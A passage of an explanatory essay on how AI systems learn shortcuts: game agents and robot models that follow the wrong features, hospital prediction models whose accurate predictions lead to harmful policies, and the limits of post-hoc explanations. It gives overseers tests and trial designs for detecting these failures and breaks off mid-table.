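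*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to other Atari games. Most of the changes made the games easier, such as stopping all the traffic in a game about crossing a road, so added difficulty couldn't explain a drop in an agent's score. About 130 people practised one game each and then played a changed version. Their scores rose on 13 of the 15 games. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, lost more than half its performance on 10 of them.

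Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts. Most of their tests don't fully support this, because a game can be easier and still be unfamiliar to the agent. A network that has never seen a stationary car may respond erratically, which would be a failure of capability, not a shortcut. The Pong result is stronger because the researchers knew which feature the agent was using instead of the ball and changed that specific feature.

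### Robots that already know what to do

Vision-language-action models control robots by turning camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket", into movements. Developers often compare them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and the best models succeed more than 95% of the time.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on these tasks, changing one aspect at a time. Rewording the instructions lowered success by 25 percentage points on average, less than almost any other change. The success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, one of the best models, fell only from 97% to 82%. The researchers ran two further tests to check whether this was because it understood language well.

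When researchers left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on tasks that involve fetching an object. They then named a different object in the same scene, and success fell almost to zero across the models tested. Recordings showed the arm still fetching the original object, as when a robot told to pick up the butter picked up the alphabet soup.

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports the same blank-instruction test on more recent models. The table gives success rates with the correct instruction and with none.

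| Model | Object tasks | Goal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% → 96% | 98% → 12% |
| X-VLA | 100% → 60% | 94% → 10% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93% → 70% | 97% → 0% |
| π0.5 | 91% → 32% | 93% → 6% |

In the object tasks, the objects on the table largely reveal which one the robot should fetch. The ten goal tasks share one scene, so a robot without instructions can't tell them apart and should succeed about one time in ten at best. The results in the last column are close to that limit. Fei and colleagues had reported a large drop for OpenVLA-OFT only on long tasks, which is hard to reconcile with its 12% here. But *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) supports the newer result. When every instruction was replaced with a phrase such as "do something", a modified version of another model, π0, still completed 96% of object tasks but only 5% of goal tasks.

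The models can therefore use instructions, but training did little to make them do so when the scene alone showed what to do. *LangForce* (2026) compared models trained with and without instructions on 24 simulated household tasks. The model trained with instructions had a success rate of 47.8%, compared with 44.6% for the one trained without them.

A blank instruction is also an unusual input, so π0.5's fall to 32% on object tasks doesn't prove that it understood the missing words. When Grant and colleagues told it *not* to do the task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 attempts. The wording does reach the network, since a simple probe of the models' internal activity identified the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy. But, as with AlphaZero, information that a probe can read doesn't necessarily affect what the system does.

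### How newer robot models fare

Recent models cope better with changes to the scene. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a score of 84.6% for π0.5 across all the LIBERO-Plus changes, the highest of 14 models. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80% for another recent model, ABot-M0, and 84% when only the instructions were reworded. These scores don't show that the models follow instructions, because rewording the instructions wouldn't lower the score of a model that ignored them.

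In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) tested whether robot models follow instructions by keeping each scene the same and asking for a different task. The robot model π0.5 completed 93.8% of the original tasks and 21.4% of the new ones. When the new instruction changed only where to put the object, it failed all 260 times.

Retraining on a single new task raised success on it from 4% to 90%, but retraining on 16 new tasks together with all the original ones raised success on the new tasks only from 26.2% to 27.5%. Hou and Zhao used a light form of retraining on one graphics card, so a larger effort might do better.

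*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff, 2026) examined π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, a newer version of a model in the table. Both reacted little when the instruction named an object that wasn't there, but strongly when the instruction was blank or gave a different direction. A model that reacts strongly to an instruction isn't necessarily following it correctly. *LA4VLA* (2026) found that a conventionally trained model appeared to obey opposite directions only when each instruction came with its usual image. With another image of the same scene, its movements no longer clearly matched the instruction.

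### How to separate features that agreed in training

The experiments on coins, paddles and instructions follow much the same procedure, which an overseer can ask a developer to carry out.

1. List the features that always agree in training, including dull ones such as position, colour and the order of events.
2. Build a situation in which two of them disagree, and keep everything else familiar. The agent should be able to act on either one. π0.5's 260 failures are ambiguous here, because it may have lacked practice at moving objects to the new places.
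3. Work out how often an agent that followed the wrong feature would succeed by accident. In CoinRun this was more than half the time.
4. Record what the agent does as well as whether it succeeds. A robot that fetches the old object has shown which feature it follows, while one that drops everything has shown only that it failed.
5. Repeat the test with any explanations that remain, as Langosco's team did with the passable wall.

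General rules about which features networks prefer are a poor substitute for testing. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour outweighed shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to seek coloured shapes in mazes and found that shape usually mattered more than colour. The agents also kept goals from early training after they were trained on something else. Brown and Young's method can predict an agent's choices from its training history, which gives overseers a reason to ask for that history, but they have tried it only in these simple mazes.

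Agents built on language models bring associations from earlier training to their tasks. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that one such agent was drawn towards keys in a grid game even when there was no door to open, perhaps because keys usually matter in games.

### Is the designer at fault?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes goal misgeneralisation as drawing incorrect general lessons from training data. One could object that the CoinRun agent's lesson was correct, because the game's designers put every coin at the far right, so running right completely solved the problem they set. Most of the scenes LIBERO's designers made likewise reveal the task without the instruction. On this view, the agent did what it was trained to do, and the designers failed to specify what they wanted.

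The objection is fair as a point about blame. Nothing in the CoinRun training levels made the coin more important than the wall beside it, and only the designers knew which one they meant. Designers can often remove this ambiguity with little effort, by moving a few coins or giving a robot several tasks in the same scene.

But the overseer has to decide whether to trust the trained agent, which behaves the same way whoever is to blame. Designers also can't remove correlations they haven't noticed. Researchers had used Pong as a test for years before anyone showed that agents were following the paddle, and a real kitchen or warehouse contains far more such correlations than Pong does.

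Given this objection, an overseer should ask the developer to show where the training environment distinguished between the goals the agent might have learned. If it never did, a high score there is little evidence of which goal the agent has, and the overseer could limit the agent to places where the features still call for the same action. A robot that does one fixed job at one workstation may never need to read its instructions, but it shouldn't be moved to a workstation where a person might tell it to stop or to fetch something else.

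Developers could also build agents that ask a person to resolve the ambiguity. Armstrong and colleagues, some of whom work for the company Aligned AI, let an agent explore 50 levels with moved coins but gave it no reward there. The agent formed two hypotheses about what had earned reward in training and showed a person a picture of each. The person chose the one with the coin, and after further training the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels. The company's method is proprietary, and the agent had to see levels where the two hypotheses conflicted before it could ask.

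## Hospital records: accurate predictions that make harmful policies

The game agents ran past the coin only after researchers moved it, but a model that guides medical treatment can go wrong simply because people use it. Doctors who follow its advice treat patients differently from the doctors whose records it was trained on, so the patterns in those records may stop holding. Predictions that were accurate under the old way of treating patients can still lead to harm.

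### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models. On one set of patients, their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each input a fixed weight and adds up the results. On another set, the networks' AUC was higher by about 0.02.

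The project also tried a method that produces readable if-then rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but one of its rules, that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia, alarmed the researchers because doctors regard asthma as a danger sign in pneumonia. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

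The models used the asthma entry, which experts call essential, but reversed its meaning. An auditor who measured only whether the models relied on the entry would have found that changing it changed the output, and might have been reassured even though the output moved in the wrong direction.

The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they couldn't read the networks to find out what else was wrong. For example, pregnant women might also have received prompt treatment, and a network's predictions might then have led doctors to send them home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could see the weight on asthma and change it. But logistic regression was less accurate, so it will be wrong about more patients of other kinds,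 and Caruana and colleagues don't estimate how many.

By 2015 the cost had largely disappeared for this problem. Caruana and colleagues returned to the data on 14,199 of the patients with a newer kind of readable model, which calculates

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j,x_k),$$

where $p$ is the probability of death and $\beta_0$ is a constant. Each $f_j$ is a curve that shows how one input raises or lowers the risk, and each $f_{jk}$ does the same for a pair of inputs. The model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a method that is much harder to read. It had learned the asthma pattern again. It also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more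 aggressive care.

An expert can repair such a model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. The size of the increase has to come from medical knowledge, because the records can't show it. The repair will tend to lower the model's score on patients held back for testing, because they received the same prompt care as the patients in the training data. Retraining without the asthma column is less dependable, since other entries, such as wheezing, may carry some of the same information.

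### Two questions about the same patient

Someone who asks about a patient's risk may want to know what will happen under current care, or what would happen if care followed the model. The answers can be very different. Suppose, using invented figures, that a hospital admits all its pneumonia patients and sends those with asthma to intensive care. It then adopts a model and starts treating patients at home if their predicted risk is below 8%.

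| Patients | Predicted risk of death | Deaths under current care | What the new rule does | Deaths if care follows the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 with asthma | 5% | 50 | Sends them home | 200 |
| 9,000 without asthma | 11% | 990 | Admits them, as before | 990 |

The 5% prediction is exactly right under current care. The hospital could safely use it to forecast next winter's deaths if treatment stayed the same. But if the hospital used it as a reason to send patients home, 150 more of them would die.

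The difference can be written as a formula. If $\pi(t\mid x)$ is the share of patients of type $x$ who receive treatment $t$ under policy $\pi$, their risk under that policy is

$$p_\pi(x)=\sum_t \pi(t\mid x)\,p(Y_t=1\mid x),$$

where $Y_t$ is 1 if a patient would die after receiving treatment $t$. A new policy changes the shares $\pi(t\mid x)$ even if every treatment works as well as before. In the example, all the patients with asthma move from a treatment with a 5% risk to one with a 20% risk.

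No patient with asthma in the hospital's records went home, so the records contain no evidence of the 20%. More records of the same kind wouldn't help, and neither would a more accurate network. Real records may include a few such patients who went home, but probably because they were less ill, so their survival would make home treatment look safer than it is.

### When the timing of a test says more than its result

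Hospital records contain many other traces of doctors' decisions. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) studied 272 kinds of laboratory test among 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of the tests (86%), the order alone, without the result, was associated with whether the patient was alive about three years later.

They then compared how well each test's result and its timing (the hour, the day of the week and the gap since the previous test of the same kind) predicted survival. For 174 tests, adding the result, the timing or both improved on a prediction from age, sex and race alone. For 118 of these (68%), timing predicted survival better than the result. White blood cell counts, which doctors use to look for infection and other illnesses, show how large the effect can be.

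| When staff did the test | Result | Three-year survival |
|---|---|---|
| 4 am | Normal | 85.4% |
| 4 pm | Abnormally low | 93.0% |
| 4 pm | Abnormally high | 91.4% |
| Less than a day after the last one | Normal | 78.9% |
| At least a year after the last one | Abnormally low | 97.4% |
| At least a year after the last one | Abnormally high | 95.3% |

Doctors seldom order a blood test in the middle of the night, or repeat one within a day, unless a patient worries them. The timing of a test therefore reflects their judgement, including impressions they never wrote down. Agniel and colleagues used deliberately simple models with one kind of test at a time, so timing might add less to a model that also had diagnoses and medicines. Part of timing's predictive value comes from where patients were, since most early-morning tests are done on people already in hospital.

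In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (2021), Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues trained neural networks on 42.9 million hospital admissions without using any test results. The inputs were basic facts about each patient and a list of what the hospital had charged for on the first day, such as scans, drugs and blood tests. The networks predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.95 for the best published models, which used full medical records. The comparison is rough because the hospitals differed, and much of the networks' accuracy came from basic facts such as age. Still, a model with full records could owe a good deal of its accuracy to what doctors had already decided.

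Such a model may predict only what doctors already suspect. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested a widely used American model for this problem on 77,582 hospital stays. The model warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

- With predictions from the whole stay, its AUC was 0.87.
- With only the predictions made before patients met the definition of sepsis, it was 0.62.
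- With only those made before doctors had ordered a test or treatment that suggested sepsis, it was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspects that some of the model's data encode "clinician suspicion", according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). The last figure may somewhat understate the model's performance. The study scored each stay by its highest prediction up to the cut-off, which patients with sepsis often reached within hours, leaving little time for a high score. But an early warning is useful only if it comes before the doctor notices the problem.

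The signal may also fade once doctors rely on the model. If they wait for an alert before ordering a blood culture, the model no longer receives the order that would have raised its estimate. In another scenario, described by Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues, a doctor orders a test for a dangerous condition and the result rules it out, but the model still reports a high risk because of the order. The doctor then orders more tests to find out why. Those orders reflect the model's output, not the doctor's own suspicion as they did in the training data.

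### How a harmful policy can raise accuracy

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a model can harm patients while its AUC stays the same or rises. Tracking accuracy can therefore miss this harm, though it would reveal a fading signal.

Their example is a cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage disease. The treatment has side effects, so the centre decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment are the ones it was helping, while those who still receive it benefit little.

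Invented figures show what happens to the AUC. Suppose there are 1,000 patients of each kind and radiotherapy has no effect on slow-growing tumours.

| | Everyone treated | Treatment follows the model |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours, alive after six months | 600 | 600 |
| Fast-growing tumours, alive after six months | 400 | 200 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The policy kills 200 people within six months, and the model looks more accurate than before. It had predicted that patients with fast-growing tumours would do worse than other patients, and withdrawing their treatment widened that gap.

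The proof covers a simple setting. The old policy treated everyone or no one, and the new one treats only patients whose predicted probability is above a threshold. The model uses one feature with two possible values, and the mix of patients stays the same. If the new policy directs treatment to patients with a good outlook, and treatment never reduces anyone's chances, the AUC can't fall. The new policy is harmful if it takes treatment away from a group that benefits, or gives it to a group that it hurts. Both results hold regardless of the model's original accuracy. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful policies that raised the AUC by more than 0.1, without assuming extreme treatment effects.

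The same change in AUC can mean opposite things, depending on the old policy and on whom the model selects for treatment:

| Whom the model selects | Old policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with a good outlook | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
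| Patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The bottom row includes a common hope for medical AI: doctors use it to find high-risk patients and give them a treatment they would otherwise have missed. If this works, fewer of those patients fall ill, so the model's warnings look mistaken and its AUC drops. An overseer who judged the model by its accuracy might withdraw it even though it was saving lives.

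The invented asthma policy falls outside this setting because the hospital already treated patients with asthma differently. Following the model would make its predictions less accurate. Patients with asthma would go from the lower death rate to the higher one, and the AUC of a model that used only asthma would fall from 0.53 to 0.46. Monitoring would detect this harm, but only after patients had died.

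### Why the usual checks can miss it

External validation usually tests the model at another hospital that still treats patients in the old way. If that hospital also gives radiotherapy to everyone, patients with fast-growing tumours will again survive for less time, and the model will pass. This is good evidence that it predicts survival under current care, but not evidence about the new policy, which neither hospital has tried.

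Monitoring accuracy after the model is in use fails for a different reason. In the radiotherapy example, the AUC goes up. Calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes, is more sensitive. The model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive six months, and only 20% do. But van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed outcomes, either because treatment stayed the same or because the change in treatment had no effect. A useful model must therefore lose calibration too. An overseer can check whether patients did better or worse than predicted, but sicker patients or another change in care could produce the same discrepancy.

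Updating the model on new records can then entrench the harm. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of ECMO, a scarce treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival, and a model predicts a lower chance for people who have had a stem-cell transplant. Without ECMO, their survival may get worse, which seems to confirm the prediction. If ECMO improves enough to save them, the hospital won't find out, because none of them receive it.

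A prediction can make it harder to learn from hospital records even if it doesn't change the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* counts a prediction as self-fulfilling even when it changes only how the outcome comes about. A patient whom nobody could have saved may die after doctors withdraw treatment, and the records will look the same as for a patient who died that way but could have lived. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, which would require hospitals to record which predictions doctors saw and acted on.

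### What would detect the harm

The most direct test is a randomised trial of the policy. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which randomly chosen caregivers get the model, others don't, and their patients' outcomes are compared. Randomising whole wards or teams makes sense because the model's advice for one patient may affect how a doctor treats the next. The trial measures what happens when people use the model, so nobody has to work out beforehand which patterns the model relies on.

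A recent trial tested CONCERN, an early-warning system that uses the kind of signal Agniel and colleagues described. Every hour, it estimates a patient's risk from how often and when nurses check on them, since nurses watch more closely when something seems wrong. The trial, whose protocol is *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, aimed to reduce deaths, cardiac arrests, unexpected transfers to intensive care and other bad outcomes. NEJM Journal Watch reports that it covered 74 hospital units and about 60,000 admissions. In units with the system, 0.55% of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the others, or about one fewer death for every 250 patients.

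A model that relies on clinicians' judgement can therefore be very useful, even if it adds no information the nurses lack. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, the system makes nurses' instincts visible to the whole care team, which can then act sooner. The system would stop working if nurses came to trust the score and made fewer extra checks. A trial planned to last a year might end before this happened, so hospitals that adopt the system should track how often nurses check on patients.

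A trial's average result can hide harm to a small group, just as average accuracy hid the failures on the rare warning sign. The researchers should therefore report results separately for the patients whose treatment the model would change most.

When a trial isn't possible, researchers can try to estimate the policy's effect from past treatment by comparing the outcomes of similar patients who were treated differently. This works only if the records include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome, and if some patients of each type received each treatment. *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* describes other ways the comparison can mislead. For example, if researchers start following patients before a treatment begins, the treated group includes only people who lived long enough to receive it, which makes the treatment look better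 than it is. For the pneumonia model, the analysis could fail because hardly any patients with asthma went home. That would still be useful to know, because it would show that the records can't support the model's advice for those patients.

A hospital can also run the model silently, so that it makes predictions for current patients but nobody treating them sees the output. The hospital can then list the patients whose care would have been different if doctors had followed the model. A doctor who saw many patients with asthma among those to be sent home would probably recognize the danger before anyone was harmed. Silent running can't measure the harm itself, because the predictions don't affect care.

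The hospital could then introduce the model in a few wards at a time, under whatever conditions the overseer sets, and compare deaths and other outcomes there with those in wards that don't have it yet. Choosing the order of the wards at random would make the rollout a randomised trial, and the hospital could stop it early if patients in the first wards did worse.

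## What explanations of a model can and cannot settle

Researchers noticed the asthma rule before it harmed anyone because one of the pneumonia models was readable. Most neural networks aren't, so researchers have developed methods to explain them after training. Some, such as saliency maps, highlight parts of an image, and others list the inputs or internal features the network relies on. These methods cost far less than a clinical trial. If they could show that a model works for the right reasons, an overseer might be able to skip some of the slower tests.

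### A correct explanation of an accurate model

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, examine a common step in research, in which scientists explain an accurate model and then treat the explanation as a finding about the world. Two checks seem to support this step. Reliability compares the model's predictions with what actually happened, and faithfulness compares the explanation with the model. In symbols,

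$$f \leftarrow h^* \leftarrow g^*, \qquad g^*=E(h^*) .$$

Here $f$ is the real process that produces the outcomes, $h^*$ is the trained model that approximates it, and $g^*$ is the explanation that a method $E$ derives from the model.

Checking reliability requires only the outcomes of $f$, and checking faithfulness requires only the model and its explanation. Neither check involves the causes and mechanisms behind the outcomes, so a scientist could have a perfectly accurate model and a perfectly faithful explanation of it without knowing whether the world works as the model does.

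Faithful explanations are hard to produce. The vision-language models, for example, described X-rays that nobody had given them. But the argument holds even when an explanation is faithful. Saliency maps for the COVID-19 detectors correctly highlighted text markers and image edges, just as they highlighted hazy lungs. To recognize the markers as a shortcut, a person had to know where the images came from and what radiologists look for.

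### Two models with the same record

The COVID-19 detectors did worse at new hospitals, so external validation could catch them. Oh and Jin also describe a case that it can't catch. One model detects a lung infection from signs of disease, while another uses the way staff positioned the patient. If positioning matches the diagnosis in every population anyone can test, the two models make the same predictions, so their validation records are identical.

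Testing at another hospital doesn't help, because both models pass again if positioning is still correlated with disease there. The positioning model would fail at a hospital without that correlation, which would reveal the problem, but the example doesn't include such hospitals.

An ill patient positioned like a healthy one could distinguish the models. By assumption, no such patient turns up, so researchers have to test the models another way. They could edit signs of disease into an X-ray without changing the patient's position, or find a ward that positions everyone the same way. Either approach requires knowledge about the disease or the ward that the validation record and the explanation don't provide.

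A faithful explanation would still help an overseer distinguish the two models, which have the same record, because one explanation would point to the lungs and the other to the patient's position. A radiologist would know that position isn't a sign of infection and that a new routine on the ward could make the second model fail. The explanation helps only if the specialist can judge the feature, which is doubtful when a model may have found something that specialists missed.

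Oh and Jin extend the argument to a model that agrees with the real process on every possible input. Such a model could still reach its answers by a different mechanism. The difference would matter to a scientist who wanted to publish the mechanism, but much less to an overseer, since the model would never give a wrong prediction. Oh and Jin accept that explanations can suggest hypotheses about the world, if independent theory or experiments support them.

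### When is a good record enough?

Reliabilist philosophers hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. On their view, a doctor may be justified in believing a model's prediction without knowing how the model works. Oh and Jin accept this for predictions and reject it only for claims about mechanisms.

The philosopher Juan Durán (2025), who applies reliabilism to algorithms, writes in *Beyond transparency* that reliability is a tendency to give correct outputs in most cases, "not merely a matter of track record." Evidence for reliability comes from technical checks such as validation, from the use of sound scientific concepts and expert knowledge, and from scrutiny by other researchers.

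Durán's example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. Its AUC was 0.95. When the researchers assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that the original result was not due to overfitting (learning the quirks of particular training examples). Durán still considers the network unreliable because whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and social conditions that aren't visible in a face. Learning which facial measurements the network used wouldn't justify its classifications.

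Durán's standard would rightly count against that network, but it could also count against a discovery. Meteorologists had good scientific reasons to doubt that coarse weather data could predict a hurricane's strength. Forecasts of new storms showed the meteorologists were too pessimistic. A strong record under new conditions can therefore sometimes outweigh a poor fit with existing knowledge.

A model's track record also applies only to the conditions under which it was measured, such as the care patients were already receiving in the pneumonia example. Overseers therefore need to know something about causes whenever acting on a prediction would change the outcome.

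Emily Sullivan, another philosopher, argues that the missing support comes from evidence outside the model. Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, uses the term "link uncertainty" for a lack of evidence connecting a model to the thing it is about. She compares three networks that are equally hard to read:

- A network that identifies melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, has low link uncertainty because doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to cancer.
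- Deep Patient, which predicts diseases from medical records, has more. Its difficulty with uncomplicated diabetes suggests that it partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests.
- A network that infers sexual orientation from dating photographs has the most. Its AUC was 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women, given five photographs of each person. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but the network also used grooming and the conventions of profile pictures.

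Sullivan concludes that how much people can learn from a network depends mainly on the amount of outside evidence, not on how hard the network is to read. But outside evidence about an input doesn't show which part of it a network uses. Doctors know that chest X-rays contain signs of pneumonia, but the COVID-19 detectors still relied on text markers. Sullivan suggests using saliency maps to rule out models that depend on obvious proxies, which assumes that people can recognize a proxy on the map.

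### Can explanations reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects?

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested that assumption by planting shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. In the training images for one category, such as the hands of children before puberty, they added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a slight blur in the background. To confirm that the network had learned the shortcut, they added the same signal to other images and checked that more than 85% of them moved into that category. For sound networks, that share had to stay below 10% for every signal.

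The researchers tried saliency maps and two other kinds of explanation. Concept methods measure how strongly the output depends on an idea the user names, and training-example rankings list the training images that most influenced a prediction.

When the researchers knew about the tag and looked at images that contained it, the saliency maps usually highlighted it, but the maps also tended to highlight it for sound networks that didn't use it. None of the saliency methods reliably revealed the blur. When the researchers tested for the tag, the stripes and the blur by name, the concept method detected the first two but missed the blur. When they tested only for ordinary medical concepts, its results for sound and faulty networks were too similar to tell apart.

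Researchers also asked 200 people to rate networks that classify dog breeds from 1 (definitely would not recommend) to 5 (definitely would). About half had trained a machine-learning model. Only some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, warning |
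|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept method | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people slightly more cautious about faulty networks even without a warning, but only people who were warned and used the concept method rejected them. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these explanations are of little use to someone who doesn't already suspect the shortcut. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) challenged that conclusion, proposing a way to compare all kinds of explanation when the shortcut is unknown and finding that some may be effective. Still, a person may miss a detectable trace of a shortcut in an explanation.

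*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) takes a newer approach, automating the search for superficial patterns that might give away the answer. A language model read training examples without their labels and proposed such patterns, each written as a short computer test. A program kept the patterns that predicted a label in two separate parts of the data. Another language model then edited each pattern out of example texts while preserving the meaning, and the researchers measured whether the classifier's output changed.

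Researchers tried this on two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. They suspected the models of relying on ten patterns in the training data, such as the association between the word "never" and contradiction. The edits confirmed that BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six, so a pattern in the data doesn't prove a particular model uses it. The method found no shortcuts in use on a separate task, judging whether reviews were positive or negative.

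This is a counterfactual test with automatically generated candidate patterns, and the discovery stage doesn't require looking inside the classifier. It can find only patterns that a language model proposes and a short program can detect in text, so finding a faint blur in an X-ray, for example, would need a different method.

### Editing skin photographs until the verdict changes

Generated images can reveal some features that nobody listed in advance. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used such images to audit five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless growths that resemble it. Two were smartphone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection. The third, DeepDerm, reproduces the melanoma network that Sullivan discusses. The fourth, ModelDerm, is an academic classifier with a later version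 approved for use in Europe. The fifth was a simplified copy of a competition winner.

For each classifier, the researchers trained a second network, called a generator, to alter photographs. If $f$ is the classifier, $x$ a photograph and $c$ a target score, the generator $G$ had to satisfy

$$f\big(G(x,c)\big)\approx c, \qquad G\big(G(x,c'),c\big)\approx x \quad\text{if } f(x)\approx c .$$

The altered photograph had to produce the target score, and the generator had to be able to reverse its changes, which kept the altered photograph close to the original. A third network was trained to distinguish altered photographs from real ones, which pushed the generator to make realistic changes. For each skin growth, the researchers produced one version that the classifier classified as benign and one that it classified as malignant.

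Two dermatologists removed pictures with visible flaws, then independently compared hundreds of the remaining pairs for each classifier without knowing which version it had called malignant. For each pair, they chose the image that looked more like melanoma and described every difference they noticed in their own words.

| What differed | Effect on the classifiers | Medical view |
|---|---|---|
| Darker growth | Usually raised the melanoma score | Recognised warning sign |
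| More colours in the growth | Usually raised it | Recognised warning sign |
| Irregular network of pigment | Raised it in three classifiers, on magnified images | Recognised warning sign |
| Brown spots on nearby skin | Raised or lowered it, depending on the classifier | Not in guidelines, but may reflect age or sun exposure |
| Hair on nearby skin | Usually lowered it on magnified images | Not an accepted sign, but may reveal the place on the body |
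| Pinker skin around the growth | Raised or lowered it, depending on the classifier | Probably lighting or colour balance |

All five classifiers used some recognised signs, but not always correctly. ModelDerm, which had not been trained on magnified images, treated darker growths in them as less likely to be melanoma, a reversal like the one with asthma.

The audit's generated pictures had suggested that pinkness lowered DeepDerm's melanoma scores and raised Scanoma's. DeGrave and colleagues confirmed this with a separate test, using ordinary software to shift the colour of 20,260 images. DeepDerm therefore depended partly on something that was probably lighting, even though the link between a mole's appearance and cancer is well established.

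Saliency maps would probably have missed most of this. Su-In Lee, who co-led the study, explains in the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024) that such maps show which parts of an image a network uses but don't capture overlapping differences in texture and tone.

The generated pictures have limits too. Darker skin around a growth often went with a higher melanoma score, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the classifiers were responding to shadows, camera settings or the patient's skin tone. The dermatologists could report only differences they noticed and could describe, so the audit may have missed patterns that people don't recognise. The audit also doesn't measure how well a classifier works. The researchers measured that with an ordinary test on 282 images from Stanford's clinics, which none of the five classifiers had used in training, and none performed satisfactorily.

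### Deleting features that look irrelevant

If people can identify what a network uses, they may be able to remove the parts they don't want. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tried this with a small language model they had trained to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted profession perfectly.

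A network's internal activity is hard to read because each unit usually responds to many unrelated things. The researchers used a tool called a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a list of activations $x$ as

$$x=\sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i+b+\varepsilon(x) .$$

Each $v_i$ is a feature, a direction in the activations that often has a recognisable meaning. Its strength on text $x$ is $f_i(x)$, which is zero for most features on any one text. The constant $b$ is the same for every text, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the part of the activations that the features don't capture.

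The researchers estimated how much setting each feature to zero would change the output, and found 67 that mattered most. For each of these, they read the texts that activated it most strongly and the words it made more likely. They switched off the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession, such as features that promoted words associated with women. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

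| Classifier | Agreement with profession | Agreement with gender | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
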